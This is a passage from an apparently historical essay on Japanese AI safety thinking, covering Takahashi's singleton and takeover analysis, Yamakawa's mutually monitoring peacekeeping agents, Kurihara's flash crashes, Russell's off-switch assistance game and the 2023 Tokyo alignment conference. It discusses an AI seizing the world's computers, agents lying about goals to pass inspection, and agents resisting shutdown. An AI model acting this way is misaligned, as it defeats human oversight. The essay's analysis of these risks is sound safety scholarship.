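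He did allow one way for a small lead to become permanent. An AI might gain a temporary advantage by luck, then use it to acquire technology or resources that make it decisive. Suppose its rivals need six months to copy a breakthrough. If the lucky AI can take over most of the world's computers in four months, it wins, but if it needs eight, its rivals catch up and restore the balance. Takahashi compared this to a "frozen accident", a chance event whose effects become fixed in history. He didn't estimate how long either process would take, so we can't judge from his argument how likely a singleton is.

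### How distance slows a large mind

His last constraint is distance. No known signal travels faster than light, so a mind spread over a large area must either think slowly or act without information from all its parts. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth. Takahashi put the human brain's response time at about 100 milliseconds, so a planet-sized mind would react about as slowly as a person. A rival with all its computers in one building could send a signal between them in less than a microsecond.

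The larger AI could station copies of itself around the world, but they would have to stay in agreement. Takahashi cited the CAP theorem, a result about computer networks. If a broken cable separates two copies, they must either wait for repairs or act at once on information that may no longer match. He also cited a proof that one failed process can prevent a group of computers from reaching agreement within any guaranteed time. He admitted that engineers can usually work around these problems if they have time to wait.

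Takahashi therefore thought an AI would find it hard to dominate through an "outward" intelligence explosion, in which it takes control of most of the world's computers. It would have to overcome its rivals and the communication delays imposed by the speed of light. In an "inward" explosion, it would keep redesigning its own hardware, which would avoid these delays but require physical experiments. For the same reason, he doubted a scenario from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge in which a computer network "wakes up" as a superintelligence. He thought such a network would react too slowly to have much control over events.

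These limits protect AIs from one another more than they protect people. Even if a planet-sized mind reacted as slowly as a person, its human opponents would be no faster, because they also need time to communicate with each other.

### What Takahashi took from Bostrom

The singleton and multipolar outcomes come from Bostrom, as does the idea that a decisive strategic advantage separates them. Takahashi cited Yamakawa for the ecosystem outcome. Takahashi himself added the upper bound, put all four outcomes on one map, and used physics and the theory of computer networks to find the branch points.

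Takahashi also gave his own version of Omohundro's argument about resources. An agent that predicts its surroundings better is more likely to achieve its goals, so it will tend to acquire computers and sensors. He thought that designers' ability to limit this tendency may determine whether the world ends up multipolar or with a singleton. Limiting it is an alignment problem, and he didn't propose a solution in his paper.

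Japanese public research programmes paid for the work, and Yamakawa was one of three people Takahashi thanked for technical advice. But the framework is largely Bostrom's, and the additions come from international physics and computer science.

### The upper bound in 2026

Progress in AI has ruled out the upper-bound scenario, at least for work done on a computer. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Takahashi suggested measuring a machine's autonomy by how long it can act without human direction. By that measure, AI is well beyond tools that need a person to direct every step.

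In this scenario, Takahashi meant a fundamental limit on what machines can do. The fact that people usually give agents their tasks could support a narrower version, but that is mostly a choice about how to use them. AI may still stop improving at some level above ours, but in his scheme that would lead to an ecosystem of superhuman AIs.

### Keeping the peace among machines

In his 2017 interview, Yamakawa had worried that more and more people would become able to destroy humanity. Yamakawa (2019), in *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society*, argued that people had never managed to keep the peace by their own efforts and that advanced AI might do it for them. He gave three conditions:

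1. The AI system operates continuously and stably.
2. It has a way of intervening in human society that keeps the peace on the basis of common values.
3. All of human society can agree on at least some minimum common value.

The paper examines only whether an AI system could be stable. Yamakawa suggested the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as a possible common value. Governments have agreed on these goals, but people who accept all of them can still fight over a dam that provides clean energy and ruins a fishery.

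He wanted the system to consist of many independent agents so that it could react quickly to local events and survive the loss of some parts. To see whether such agents would get along, he imagined that people had sent a group of them to make another planet habitable. The agents can build more of themselves and all have the same mission. He chose this setting partly to keep readers' own histories from biasing their judgement.

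The agents still come into conflict, because each has to turn the mission into smaller goals that suit its body, its task and its surroundings. Yamakawa called the resulting network of goals the agent's local values. For example, of two agents trying to make the planet habitable, one might plan to flood a valley to make a lake while the other plans to build a power station there. An agent's local values tend to become fixed, because it would never finish anything if it reconsidered its goals every few minutes. It also starts to protect its hardware, because it can't serve the mission if it breaks.

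Yamakawa argued that the agents could live in peace if each believed that all the others had socially acceptable goals. He identified three barriers to this:

- **Communication.** Links between agents sometimes fail. Like Takahashi, Yamakawa cited the CAP theorem, and concluded that agents that keep working through a break must accept delays in sharing information.
- **Comprehension.** Agents with different bodies and experience may understand the same goal differently. "Prepare the valley" could mean one thing to a digging machine and another to a planting machine.
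- **Computation.** Each agent has to check its goals against everyone else's. If 1,000 agents have 20 goals each, there are about 200 million pairs of goals to compare, and the goals keep changing.

Agents would respond by teaming up with others that look like them, because machines with the same design probably have similar goals. Members of each team would work well together, but the teams would compete for resources. In the worst case they would fight, and even before that they would divert resources from the mission to attack and defence.

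Yamakawa's solution was a "distributed goal management system". When two agents conflict, a third judges how much each one's goal contributes to the mission, and both must obey its decision. If an agent can't correct its own goals, another agent gives it new ones. Agents also monitor one another, and in an emergency they can suspend a suspicious agent's actions or temporarily shut it down. The system takes account of what each agent can understand when it assigns these roles. Yamakawa based the idea on research into multi-agent planning that began in the 1990s, and acknowledged that many technical problems remained.

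### Does the system need a ruler?

Yamakawa wanted to avoid relying on one central machine, but his system may not achieve this. Suppose one arbitrator rules in favour of the lake and another rules in favour of the power station. A supreme arbitrator that chose between the rulings would be a central controller, but if nobody chose, the arbitrators would be in conflict, as the builders already are.

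A fixed rule might solve this, such as choosing an arbitrator by lottery from the agents able to understand the dispute. Electing one wouldn't make sense because, as Yamakawa pointed out, counting votes is meaningless when programs can copy themselves without limit. A lottery would have to guard against copies too, perhaps by giving one ticket to each physical machine. If a failure cut communication between two halves of the planet, each half might draw its own arbitrator, and the agents would then have to wait for repairs or live with contradictory rulings.

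So the system could probably work without a central machine, but every agent would still have to obey the same mission and rules, and whoever writes them would have much of the power of a central controller. Yamakawa saw part of this problem, as he expected the system to start out with human operators and warned that they might influence it arbitrarily.

Yamakawa also wrote that his proposal was consistent with the philosopher Phil Torres's "Friendly Supersingleton Hypothesis". Yamakawa and Matsuo later summarised the hypothesis in *Life revolution scenario* as the idea that humanity gains security by giving up its right to govern to a friendly global singleton. Yamakawa's version would run on many machines instead of one, but it would feel much the same to the people it governed, because both systems would have one set of goals and the power to enforce them worldwide.

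A bigger weakness is that Yamakawa assumed the agents would never pretend, lie or betray one another. This excludes much of the alignment problem, because an agent that lied about its goals could pass its neighbours' inspections and perhaps become an arbitrator.

Yamakawa also hoped that agents would cling to life less than people do, because their software can be stored and restarted. But in the society he described, agents that are no longer useful stay switched off, so an agent that cared about unfinished work could still have a reason to resist being shut down.

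This paper reached English-speaking readers much sooner than Takahashi's. Yamakawa published it in an English-language journal, and the collection *Artificial Superintelligence* reprinted it. The collection also included work by foreign researchers, such as Kristen Carlson's proposal to make AGI safe with distributed ledgers, the technology behind Bitcoin.

### The end of evolution

In December 2019 Yamakawa suggested on social media that the singularity is essentially the point where evolution's strategy reaches its limit. He described that strategy as combining independent individuals, growing diversity and local competition. Kazuo Okanoya, who studies the evolution of language, was among those who replied that they had come to a similar view at about the same time. According to WBAI's announcement, which survives in part on Hatena Bookmark, Hiroshi Nakagawa then proposed a seminar. Nakagawa,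 Yamakawa and Okanoya held it in March 2020 under the title "The end of biological evolution and the world after the Singularity".

The idea fits Yamakawa's worry about destructive technology. When two kinds of finch compete for seeds, the loser may die out but other life continues, whereas everyone may lose when the competitors are groups with weapons that can destroy the biosphere. The agents in his 2019 paper keep their independence and diversity but must accept limits on competition. He and Matsuo later went further and argued that people should hand control of technology to a society of digital life.

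Okanoya's reply is a possible but weak case of independent discovery within Japan, because it came after Yamakawa had posted the idea.

### Machines that behave well alone and badly together

Satoshi Kurihara, an AI researcher at Keio University, published *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("What the AI threat really is, and coexistence between people and AI") in a journal of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications around early 2021. He started from machines that already existed and distinguished between AI as a tool, autonomous AI and AI that lives with people.

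A tool, such as an automatic washing machine, carries out its maker's purpose, while an autonomous AI has its own goal, chooses how to pursue it and can learn new ways of doing so. By this standard, a robot vacuum cleaner is a tool, even though it seems to have a will. Kurihara warned that autonomous AI would be harder to control and must never rewrite its own goals. He also thought Japan could still compete in autonomous AI, although it had fallen far behind the United States and China in machine learning.

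An AI that lives with people would be autonomous, adapt to its situation and help people be creative. Kurihara had worked on a project to make a new comic in the style of the late Osamu Tezuka. An AI generated plots for human writers to develop, and the team found the coherent ones dull. The finished story came from a jumble that included a philosopher, an actor, Greece and the Tokyo district of Hibiya. Kurihara enjoyed the result but worried that a biased AI partner might gradually distort how people create without their noticing.

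Kurihara's most important point for safety is that even simple tools can be dangerous in large numbers. In a flash crash, share prices collapse within moments because of automated trading. In his scenario, a few programs detect a burst of posts about a disaster and sell. The price drops, which triggers other programs to sell and lowers it further, until nearly all of them are selling. Every program has worked as its engineers intended, but they couldn't easily have foreseen the crash because each company keeps its trading rules secret. Kurihara feared that swarms of armed drones could fail in a similar way.

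Flash crashes are a problem for Yamakawa's system, which looks for agents whose goals conflict with the mission or with one another. A crash can happen when many trading programs do the same reasonable thing at once, even if none of them sabotages another or misunderstands its goals. An arbitrator that examined each program separately would approve them all. To prevent a crash, it would also have to model the whole group, or at least halt trading when prices fell too fast.

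Kurihara thought the only realistic way to control complex AI was to have other AI monitor it, and that people would have less and less room to intervene. But the monitors would also form a group, and if they all used similar rules for shutting down suspicious systems, one false alarm could spread among them as selling spreads through a market.

He cited an article he co-wrote about the comic, his own book on AI weapons and a book by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but no research on AI alignment. His interest in living with AI came mainly from work on how people and machines interact, and he was less concerned with whether humanity would survive.

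### A joint paper with Stuart Russell

The British computer scientist Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, is one of the best-known researchers on AI control. In October 2020 he took part in an online symposium on AI and brain science organised by Kenji Doya, a neuroscientist in Okinawa and an adviser to WBAI. The programme Doya sent out (Doya, 2020, *International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Brain Science 2020 Online*) lists Russell, Doya, Arisa Ema and Hiroaki Kitano as speakers in a session on ethics chaired by Masamichi Sakagami. The five then wrote a paper together.

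Doya, Ema and colleagues (2022), in *Social impact and governance of AI and neurotechnologies*, made two main proposals for controlling AI, one of which was Russell's "assistance game". In this game, a machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences, but it doesn't know what they are and has to learn about them from what people do. This uncertainty gives it a reason to let people switch it off.

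Suppose the hospital robot now wants whatever the staff want. It estimates a 90% chance that its remaining deliveries are worth 35 points to them, and a 10% chance that the medicine is contaminated and delivering it would be worth −100. If the robot dodges the nurse and carries on, the expected value is 0.9 × 35 − 0.1 × 100 = 21.5. If it lets her decide, and she stops it only when the medicine is contaminated, the expected value is 0.9 × 35 = 31.5, so it should let her reach the switch.

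This result depends on the robot being uncertain and trusting the nurse's judgement. If the robot were sure the medicine was fine, it would gain nothing by letting her decide. If it expected her to stop a third of the good deliveries by mistake, letting her decide would be worth only 21 points, so the robot would avoid her again. Doya and colleagues acknowledged that people aren't perfectly rational and warned that the method fails if a robot's initial beliefs rule out anything close to what people really want.

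They also proposed applying the lessons of democracy to AI, arguing that no single program should have unlimited control. Many different open-source AIs with overlapping abilities would explain their answers, sit on committees and review one another's work, as scientists do. Selfish agents would eventually lose their place in the group. This resembles Yamakawa's system, but it relies more on spreading power and less on binding rulings. It would work only if the AIs were different enough not to make the same mistakes.

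The second proposal follows a discussion of Doya's experiments with small robots called Cyber Rodents. The robots recharged themselves from battery packs and exchanged parts of their programs by infrared, with small random changes. A robot that ran out of power left the colony. Over time, the robots evolved reward functions that encouraged them to seek batteries and mates. Self-preservation came from selection in these experiments, whereas Ichisugi had expected engineers to build it in and Omohundro had expected it to follow from other goals.

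Doya and colleagues called their two proposals "rather orthogonal" and suggested that future designs might combine them. This may be hard because a machine in an assistance game aims only to satisfy people's preferences, whereas the democratic proposal is meant for agents that may set their own goals. An agent that had evolved to value its battery might not give it up just because a person wanted it to. The proposals are compatible only if the agents choose their own sub-goals and still treat human preferences as final.

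Judging by the references, the co-authors mostly placed their existing ideas side by side. The section on assistance games draws on Russell's book and his work with colleagues, while the section on autonomous agents draws heavily on Doya's robot research. A Japanese research project sponsored the symposium, but the more fully developed proposal came from Berkeley. The paper also introduced international readers to a Japanese idea, Article 9 of JSAI's guidelines, which sets a rule for AI itself.

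Doya and colleagues wanted people to take part in all decisions except simple, routine ones. Yamakawa had designed his system to run without human help, and Kurihara expected the human role to shrink. The joint paper raises the question of how people could keep supervising an ever-growing number of AIs, but does not answer it.

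## The 2023 Japan AI Alignment Conference and the appeal to culture

On 11 and 12 March 2023, the London AI safety company Conjecture and Ryota Kanai's company Araya held the Japan AI Alignment Conference in Tokyo. The conference focused on alignment, whereas Beneficial AI Tokyo in 2017 had covered topics from privacy to arms races. Their first listed goal was to introduce Japanese AI researchers to the control problem, the difficulty of keeping a very capable AI under human control.

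Some of the Japanese guests found the ideas hard to follow. The organisers attributed this to their own presentation, the word "alignment" and, more speculatively, the influence of Buddhism and Shinto.

### Who paid for it

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Conjecture $72,827. Caleb Parikh assessed the application and explained the decision in the fund's grant report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Parikh knew of very little AI safety outreach to strong academic communities in Asia and hoped talented Japanese researchers would move into the field or work with people already in it.

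Parikh also worried that the event might give Conjecture more influence, having concerns about its chief executive's judgement. Another worry was that Conjecture had its own money and might have held the conference anyway, in which case the grant would in effect have paid for whatever else the company did with the money it saved. Parikh guessed that these worries cut the grant's value to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

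Parikh was unfamiliar with AI research in Japan and so found it hard to assess the Japanese guest list. Yamakawa had answered a survey by Bostrom and others more than a decade earlier, but contact between the two communities still depended on a few individuals.

### What the visitors and the hosts talked about

Saturday was mostly for introductions. According to the *JAC2023 Agenda*, Connor Leahy of Conjecture would open the meeting, and Kanai and Jaan Tallinn would then compare AI safety in Japan and the West. A researcher from abroad would have half an hour to introduce alignment, the same time given to the Japanese participants to present all of their own research. In the afternoon, Leahy and Eliezer Yudkowsky would take questions on the risks of AI. Small groups would then discuss subjects such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

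On Sunday morning the participants gave their own talks. The programme that Conjecture and Araya published lists Yamakawa on "Life revolution and Digital sapience", Kanai on consciousness and intelligence, and an unnamed speaker on embodiment, the idea that intelligence depends on having a body. Among the visitors, Richard Ngo spoke on the arguments for expecting misalignment and Siméon Campos on the governance of AGI. Broadly, the visitors asked how AI might go wrong and who could stop it, while Yamakawa and Kanai were more interested in what sort of being an AI might become.

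Some Western researchers did work on machine consciousness, though not many. Rob Long, an American philosopher, gave a talk on AI sentience, and the Long-Term Future Fund had approved $10,840 for his workshop on consciousness in AI systems. Parikh remarked that surprisingly few people were studying the subject.

The choice of guests may also explain some of the contrast. Araya, whose founder is a consciousness researcher, invited the Japanese participants. A company like Toyota might have invited people more concerned with factory accidents, and the visitors might then have left with a different impression of what Japanese people think about.

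### What the organisers' survey can show

Sixty-five people took part: 21 from the West, 27 from Japan and 17 online. The organisers had planned for 30 to 40 and had to turn some people away. Conjecture surveyed the participants afterwards, and 91% of respondents said they would recommend the conference to a friend. Nearly all the Japanese respondents said they knew more about alignment than before, and most respondents expressed urgency and concern about it.

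Conjecture did not publish the number of replies, so 91% could mean 10 out of 11 people or 59 out of 65. Attendees who felt the weekend was a waste of time might also have been less likely to fill out the form. People's own reports of what they learned are weak evidence, because nobody tested them before and after the conference.

The survey's negative findings are more credible, since the organisers had no reason to exaggerate them. Western participants tended to find the event less helpful, and one found it no help at all. Conjecture concluded that people who already knew the field had probably made no progress in their research. Some of them appreciated having longer to talk to one another, but they could have done that without meeting in Tokyo.

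Participants' actions after the conference are better evidence of its effect than their written feedback. They set up a Slack group on alignment in Japan that soon had nearly 150 members, and some began translating texts. Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time. The hire is the most impressive of these results because Araya had to pay a salary, whereas joining a Slack group is free. Conjecture was also talking to two researchers about projects. Its moderate hope for the conference had been to meet two or three sharp people eager to work on alignment, so it roughly achieved that.

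It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without the conference, though some of those 150 people would probably have found one another anyway. AI Safety Tokyo had started two months earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-4 two days after the conference ended. Kadoi started a discussion on the forum LessWrong that weekend, *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*, in which one contributor predicted that public attitudes would soon change because mainstream newspapers had begun to cover the risks.

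Conjecture left open whether the event had succeeded. It described a "World A", in which a few students and companies chat about alignment but contribute nothing new, and a "World B", in which the conversation grows and leads to research. The early results were compatible with both. Parikh later heard that some Japanese participants were thinking of founding an alignment organisation, which was some evidence for World B.

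### A word that doesn't translate

The participants discussed the word "alignment" at length. Japanese writers usually borrow a foreign technical term by spelling out its sound in katakana, a phonetic script, but they haven't settled on one spelling for "alignment". Tohoku University's Society and AI Research Division uses *araimento*, while *WIRED*'s Japanese edition uses *arainmento*.

People at the conference thought that borrowing the word "alignment" from English made the idea of a misaligned AI less intuitive in Japanese, and that this might hold back an alignment community in Japan. An English speaker who has never heard of AI safety can guess what a "misaligned" AI is, because shelves and teeth can be misaligned too. A Japanese reader may know the borrowed word only as a mechanics' term for the angle of a car's wheels, if at all.

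Writers have to explain the word "alignment", and the explanation can distort it. In April 2023, *WIRED*'s Japanese edition ran a headline about applying the "brake" of AI alignment before humanity perishes, but alignment is more like steering a car than slowing it down. Another headline from the same month said that the practice of AI alignment "from Japan" had begun. This overstated Japan's role, since a London company had helped introduce the subject there only a few weeks before.

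Yamakawa had noticed a similar problem with "existential risk". He told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that a literal translation, "survival risk", has different nuances in Japanese and that people might not understand it.

However, better translations would be of limited help. In *The best AI safety introductions for Japanese speakers*, another online discussion, a member of AI Safety Tokyo pointed out that Japanese readers already had unlimited machine translation in their browsers. A second member thought the real problem was that nobody had explained why Anglo-American views on AI were relevant in Japan.

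Conjecture's introduction to alignment didn't fill that gap. The organisers had prepared a memo in both languages on the difference between AI safety and AI alignment, but participants wanted more of the history, and Conjecture admitted that its talk was too quick and too technical. A rushed technical talk in the audience's second language would be enough to explain their difficulty without appealing to religion.

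### Buddhism, Shinto and superintelligence

The organisers nevertheless thought there was a deeper explanation. Conjecture's simple version was that Japan is more optimistic about technology than the West and expects to live in harmony with AI. In what it called a more nuanced version, assumptions from Buddhism and Shinto lead Japanese thinkers to conclude that "superintelligence will be conscious and aligned by default". Conjecture cited the seriousness of Japanese research on machine consciousness and quoted a senior RIKEN researcher who thought it "obviously impossible to control a superintelligence" but possible to live alongside one.

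The religious part of the argument is old. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) summarised it before testing whether Japanese people feel differently about robots. Shinto grew out of animism, the belief that spirits can inhabit objects. If a stone or a tree can have a spirit, then perhaps a robot can. Buddhism doesn't teach that people have an unchanging soul that machines lack, and the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that robots could realise their Buddha-nature as people can. Christians, Jews and Muslims have more reason for unease, because a machine in human form can look like an idol or an attempt to take over God's role.

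This might lead someone to expect a superintelligence to be conscious, but it gives no reason to expect it to be aligned. People are conscious, and some of them cheat and murder. Shinto also doesn't teach that spirits are always friendly, so an animist who took its stories seriously would be careful around a superintelligence. In the tenth century, for example, the imperial court blamed a series of deaths and a lightning strike on the ghost of Sugawara no Michizane, a minister who had died in exile, and worshippers built a shrine in Kyoto to calm him.

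The RIKEN researcher's remark doesn't support the idea of alignment by default either. Even if people can live alongside something, it may go badly if nobody makes an effort. People in Hokkaido live alongside brown bears without assuming that the bears mean well. Many Western pessimists also believe the first half of the remark, and researchers abroad have made similar proposals for living with AI.

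### What Yamakawa and his colleagues expected

In Yamakawa's 2017 interview, the Future of Life Institute asked him why Japan seemed more welcoming to robots. He first objected that people everywhere have more in common than not. He then described the traditional belief that *kami*, or spirits, dwell in all things, which blurs the boundaries between people, other living things and machines. He thought this was why robot characters such as Astro Boy and Doraemon live among humans in Japanese comics and cartoons. He also connected Japan's acceptance of diversity with his view that a mixture of humans and AIs would have a better chance of survival.

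In the same interview, he warned that AI could contribute to human extinction and called for safety work to move quickly. He thought people underestimated the danger because of normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will stay all right because they have been so far. Expecting a superintelligence to be aligned by default would be a good example of this bias.

He was no more relaxed about AI risk in his 2019 paper on keeping the peace among machines. Kurihara warned about flash crashes, and Ichisugi called for regulating intelligent robots as potential weapons. None of the three researchers assumed that AI would be aligned by default.

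Conjecture could reply that these men are exceptions, perhaps because they had read more foreign work than their colleagues. That explanation fits Yamakawa, who drew on Bostrom and Omohundro, better than it fits Ichisugi, who seems to have got his proposals from Japanese machine-safety engineering.

This objection doesn't rule out a weaker cultural explanation, that culture might affect which remedy people prefer even if it doesn't affect how much danger they see. Two researchers could agree that a superintelligence might kill everyone, yet one might look for a way to control it and the other for a way to get along with it. About a year and a half after the conference, Kadoi described something like this in his own thinking. He wrote that he expected people could build an affinity with AI and that, from "a Japanese animistic and polytheistic cultural background", he had come to ask how humanity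 and AGI could coexist and prosper. He thought many others in Japan were asking the same question.

This is good evidence of how Kadoi understands his own interests, but people are often wrong about where their ideas come from. MacDorman and colleagues reported that Japanese robotics researchers commonly mentioned Shinto animism as a reason for Japan's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing in it when asked about themselves.

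In the LessWrong discussion, a lawyer who had lived in Tokyo for twelve years suggested a different cultural explanation. He said that English-language writers tend to argue from abstract premises to a small chance of a very specific catastrophe, and conclude that people must act at once. He thought Japanese audiences would respond better to an argument that began with their own circumstances, found a high chance of social disruption, and concluded that they should urgently gather information. Another contributor, who had attended the conference, was struck that he had met nobody with experience running aviation, nuclear energy or other systems that lives depend on. He thought down-to-earth arguments should do well in a country famous for avoiding risk.

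Ichisugi had made this kind of argument nine years earlier, when he wrote about slow robot arms and limits on kinetic energy. It did not attract many people to the field, though he had given it only a few paragraphs.

### Does Japan love robots?

The cultural explanation is appealing largely because Japan is often seen as a country at ease with robots. *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, an essay by former MIT Media Lab director Joi Ito, quotes Astro Boy's creator, Osamu Tezuka, as saying that Japanese people accept robots as they accept insects and rocks, with "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance". But in Tezuka's own story, a scientist builds Astro Boy to replace his son and then rejects the robot.

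"Techno-animism" is the theory that Japanese people see a soul in artificial objects. Makoto Kureha, who wrote a critique of the theory, noted that people sometimes present this attitude as Japan's advantage in building a society where humans and machines coexist.

MacDorman and colleagues compared 237 staff at Osaka University with 479 at Indiana University. When asked directly to rate their preference on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), Japanese men averaged −1.76 and American men −2.23. Both groups clearly preferred people, though the Japanese men's preference was slightly weaker.

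They also used an implicit association test, which measures how fast people sort things into categories. A participant might press one key for robots and pleasant words and another for humans and unpleasant words, then repeat the task with robots and humans swapped. Someone who is faster when humans share a key with pleasant words presumably associates pleasantness more with humans than with robots. The test is meant to reduce the temptation to give a respectable answer, although it may detect associations picked up from the surrounding culture rather than a person's own opinions. The average score for men was −0.40 in both countries, so both groups found humans more pleasant than robots.

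A second test paired robots and humans with weapons. Both groups linked weapons more closely with robots than with humans, and the link was slightly stronger among the Americans. University staff may not be typical of either country, and 95% of the Japanese participants were men.

*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern with Japanese and Dutch participants. The Japanese participants were more positive about robots when asked directly, but the implicit tests showed no difference between the groups. Perhaps Japanese people say in questionnaires that they like robots because they have so often heard that they do.

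An earlier survey of 467 people in seven countries, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007), gave more confusing results. It scored negative attitudes from 1 to 5 on three subjects: interacting with robots, their effect on society, and robots with emotions. The Japanese were quite relaxed about interaction, averaging 1.75, though the British (1.67) and Americans (1.49) were at least as comfortable. On robots with emotions, the Japanese had the most negative average, at 2.84. This fits poorly with the view that Shinto makes people comfortable with machines that have an inner life, but only the difference from Germany was statistically significant.

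Bartneck and colleagues also concluded that the Japanese were worried about the effect of robots on society. Their averages hardly support this, because participants from four of the other six countries were more worried. The Japanese sample was also unrepresentative of the country, since 81 of the 135 participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

The best evidence for a cultural difference comes from experiments in which people had to make choices. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), participants played two economic games in which they could cooperate with a partner or take advantage of it. Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, but Japanese participants treated both alike. According to *Philosophy*, a summary from LMU, the Munich university where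 Karpus works, the researchers attributed this to Westerners feeling guilty about exploiting a person but not a machine, while people in Japan feel equally guilty about both.

This finding could help explain why a Japanese researcher would want to treat a superintelligence with dignity, but it doesn't show that Japanese people expect dignity in return. The experiment measured how people behave towards a cooperative machine, and a superintelligence might not cooperate.

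Karpus also conjectured that if people in Japan respect robots as they do humans, driverless taxis might take off in Tokyo long before they do in Berlin, London or New York. By then, the American company Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. Having a company that can build the cars and regulators who allow them on the road seems to matter more than respect for robots.

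### How to separate culture from circumstances

One institutional explanation for the lack of interest in alignment in Japan is that hardly anyone had tried to create it. Parikh knew of little outreach in Singapore or South Korea either, and those countries have quite different religious mixtures. Takahashi described ministries and academics as busy with bias, privacy and copyright. Yoshinori Okamoto observed in *AI Alignment as Legal Science* that Japanese legal scholarship had not treated alignment as part of its field. A young researcher who wanted to study alignment would have struggled to find a supervisor, a grant or a job.

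Circumstances might also explain the preference for coexistence. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion wondered whether promoting alignment in Japan was worth the effort, since most of the progress towards powerful AI seemed to come from the United States. If that is right, a researcher in Tokyo has little influence over how an American company trains its models but will have to live with the results. A researcher in Lisbon with no Shinto background is in the same position. Yamakawa reasoned similarly in 2024, assuming that somebody else would probably build the superintelligence.

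Language may also play a part. The Japanese name of Tohoku University's division contains *kyōsei*, a word for coexistence or symbiosis, but its English name is "Society and AI". Japanese officials also use *kyōsei* for policies on disability, dementia and immigration. A researcher who writes about *kyōsei* with AI may be following the conventions of grant applications rather than drawing on Shinto.

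Researchers who study attitudes to robots also struggle to separate possible causes. *Cultural differences in people’s reactions and applications of robots*, a review of Asian and Western attitudes, offers three explanations: history, religion and exposure to the technology. It is hard to choose between them by comparing Japan with the United States, because the countries differ in all three.

It would be more useful to compare Japan with China and Portugal. China shares much of Japan's Buddhist and Confucian heritage but has companies near the frontier of AI, while Portugal has neither that heritage nor such companies. If religion matters most, Chinese researchers should talk about superintelligence more like Japanese researchers than the Portuguese do. If having a leading AI industry matters most, Portuguese researchers should be the closer match. The survey by Bartneck and colleagues offers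 a hint, though only about robots. Japanese answers about interacting with robots differed significantly from Chinese answers but not from British ones, which is the reverse of what we would expect from shared religious traditions.

Comparisons within Japan would help too. If animism makes people expect a friendly superintelligence, Japanese people who hold animist beliefs should expect one more often than those who don't. Defenders of the theory could answer that culture influences people who no longer believe in its religions. That is reasonable, but they would then have to name another measurable sign of that influence. Japanese researchers who move to a San Francisco laboratory offer another test. If they soon start to talk about control, their surroundings probably matter more than their upbringing.

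Any such study would need questions about AGI itself. The surveys described here are about robots that talk, help or play games, and someone who is fond of a robot dog can still be terrified of a superintelligence. A more direct question would be how likely an AGI is to treat people well if its developers make no special effort to ensure it.

The conference survey offers limited evidence about the role of culture. After two days of talks, most respondents felt urgency and concern about alignment. If the Japanese respondents did too, as seems likely, then either their religious assumptions were very easy to overcome or many of them had never heard the argument before.

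## Alignment groups since 2023 and their research

Japan had about 80 events on AI safety in the year to mid-2026, but the groups behind them employ the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Both figures come from Koskinen, who estimated that another $2.1 million would raise the number of paid posts to 44. That may be optimistic, because Koskinen also puts the full cost of a mid-career researcher at $60,000 a year, and at that rate 41 or 42 more people would cost about $2.5 million.

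People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026 and received only tiny grants for venue fees. About a dozen of Koskinen's contacts had come to Japan, worked on AI safety for six months, found no funding and left the field.

### The organisations

Blaine William Rogers founded AI Safety Tokyo, according to the group's events page, *Interested in AI Safety?*. The group started in January 2023 with weekly seminars and now meets once a month. It holds its seminars in English and tells Japanese readers that ALIGN runs study groups in Japanese. AI Safety Tokyo lists 29 members and guests, including software engineers, a technology lawyer and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

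ALIGN was probably founded in September 2023. Takahashi gave the date as September 2024, but his slides are dated 30 June 2024, when ALIGN already had about 100 active members on Slack. The *Tokyo AI Safety 2025 Call for Papers* also records that ALIGN helped to run a conference in April 2024. Takahashi probably typed the wrong year, as he did elsewhere in the slides when he dated the Future of Life Institute to 2024 instead of 2014. The 2023 date also fits with the fact that some participants were thinking of founding an alignment organisation after the March 2023 conference. He may instead have confused the founding with a symposium that ALIGN held in about September 2024 to celebrate it.

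ALIGN's director, Yusuke Hayashi, is a former Bank of Japan employee who works on physics and machine learning. According to his slides, ALIGN had more than 290 community members by June 2025 (Hayashi, 2025, *AIアライメントの新たな地平*, "New horizons for AI alignment"). It has run webinars, study groups and a contest for scenarios about superintelligence, and in July 2024 it planned to launch the first introductory alignment course in Japanese. In June 2024, Takahashi aimed to make alignment a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within 18 months. Koskinen's account of politicians and the public in 2026 suggests that ALIGN missed this target, at least outside universities.

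AI Safety Tokyo and the company Noeon Research started the Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS) in April 2024, when 105 people attended two days of talks in Tokyo. AI Safety Tokyo advertised it as a way to meet Japanese specialists who are "often overlooked outside of Japan", in subjects such as artificial life and consciousness. But only about a fifth of attendees were native Japanese speakers.

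The second conference lasted one afternoon in April 2025. The announcement, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025*, listed a workshop by Kanai on consciousness and another by Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI on securing advanced AI. The third conference took place in Oxford. None of the eight confirmed speakers listed in *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* worked at a Japanese institution, though two people from Noeon took part in a panel. Koskinen explained that the conference was good enough for Noeon to pitch it in Oxford, and that Tokyo lacked the funding to keep it.

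Noeon Research, headquartered in Tokyo with about 30 staff, is trying to build its own general AI system. Andrei Krutikov is its chief executive, and Rogers works there. The company operates in English. A job advertisement, *Senior Backend Engineer, Automated Reasoning* (2026), required no Japanese and offered 14 to 17 million yen a year, more than twice Koskinen's figure for a mid-career researcher in Japan.

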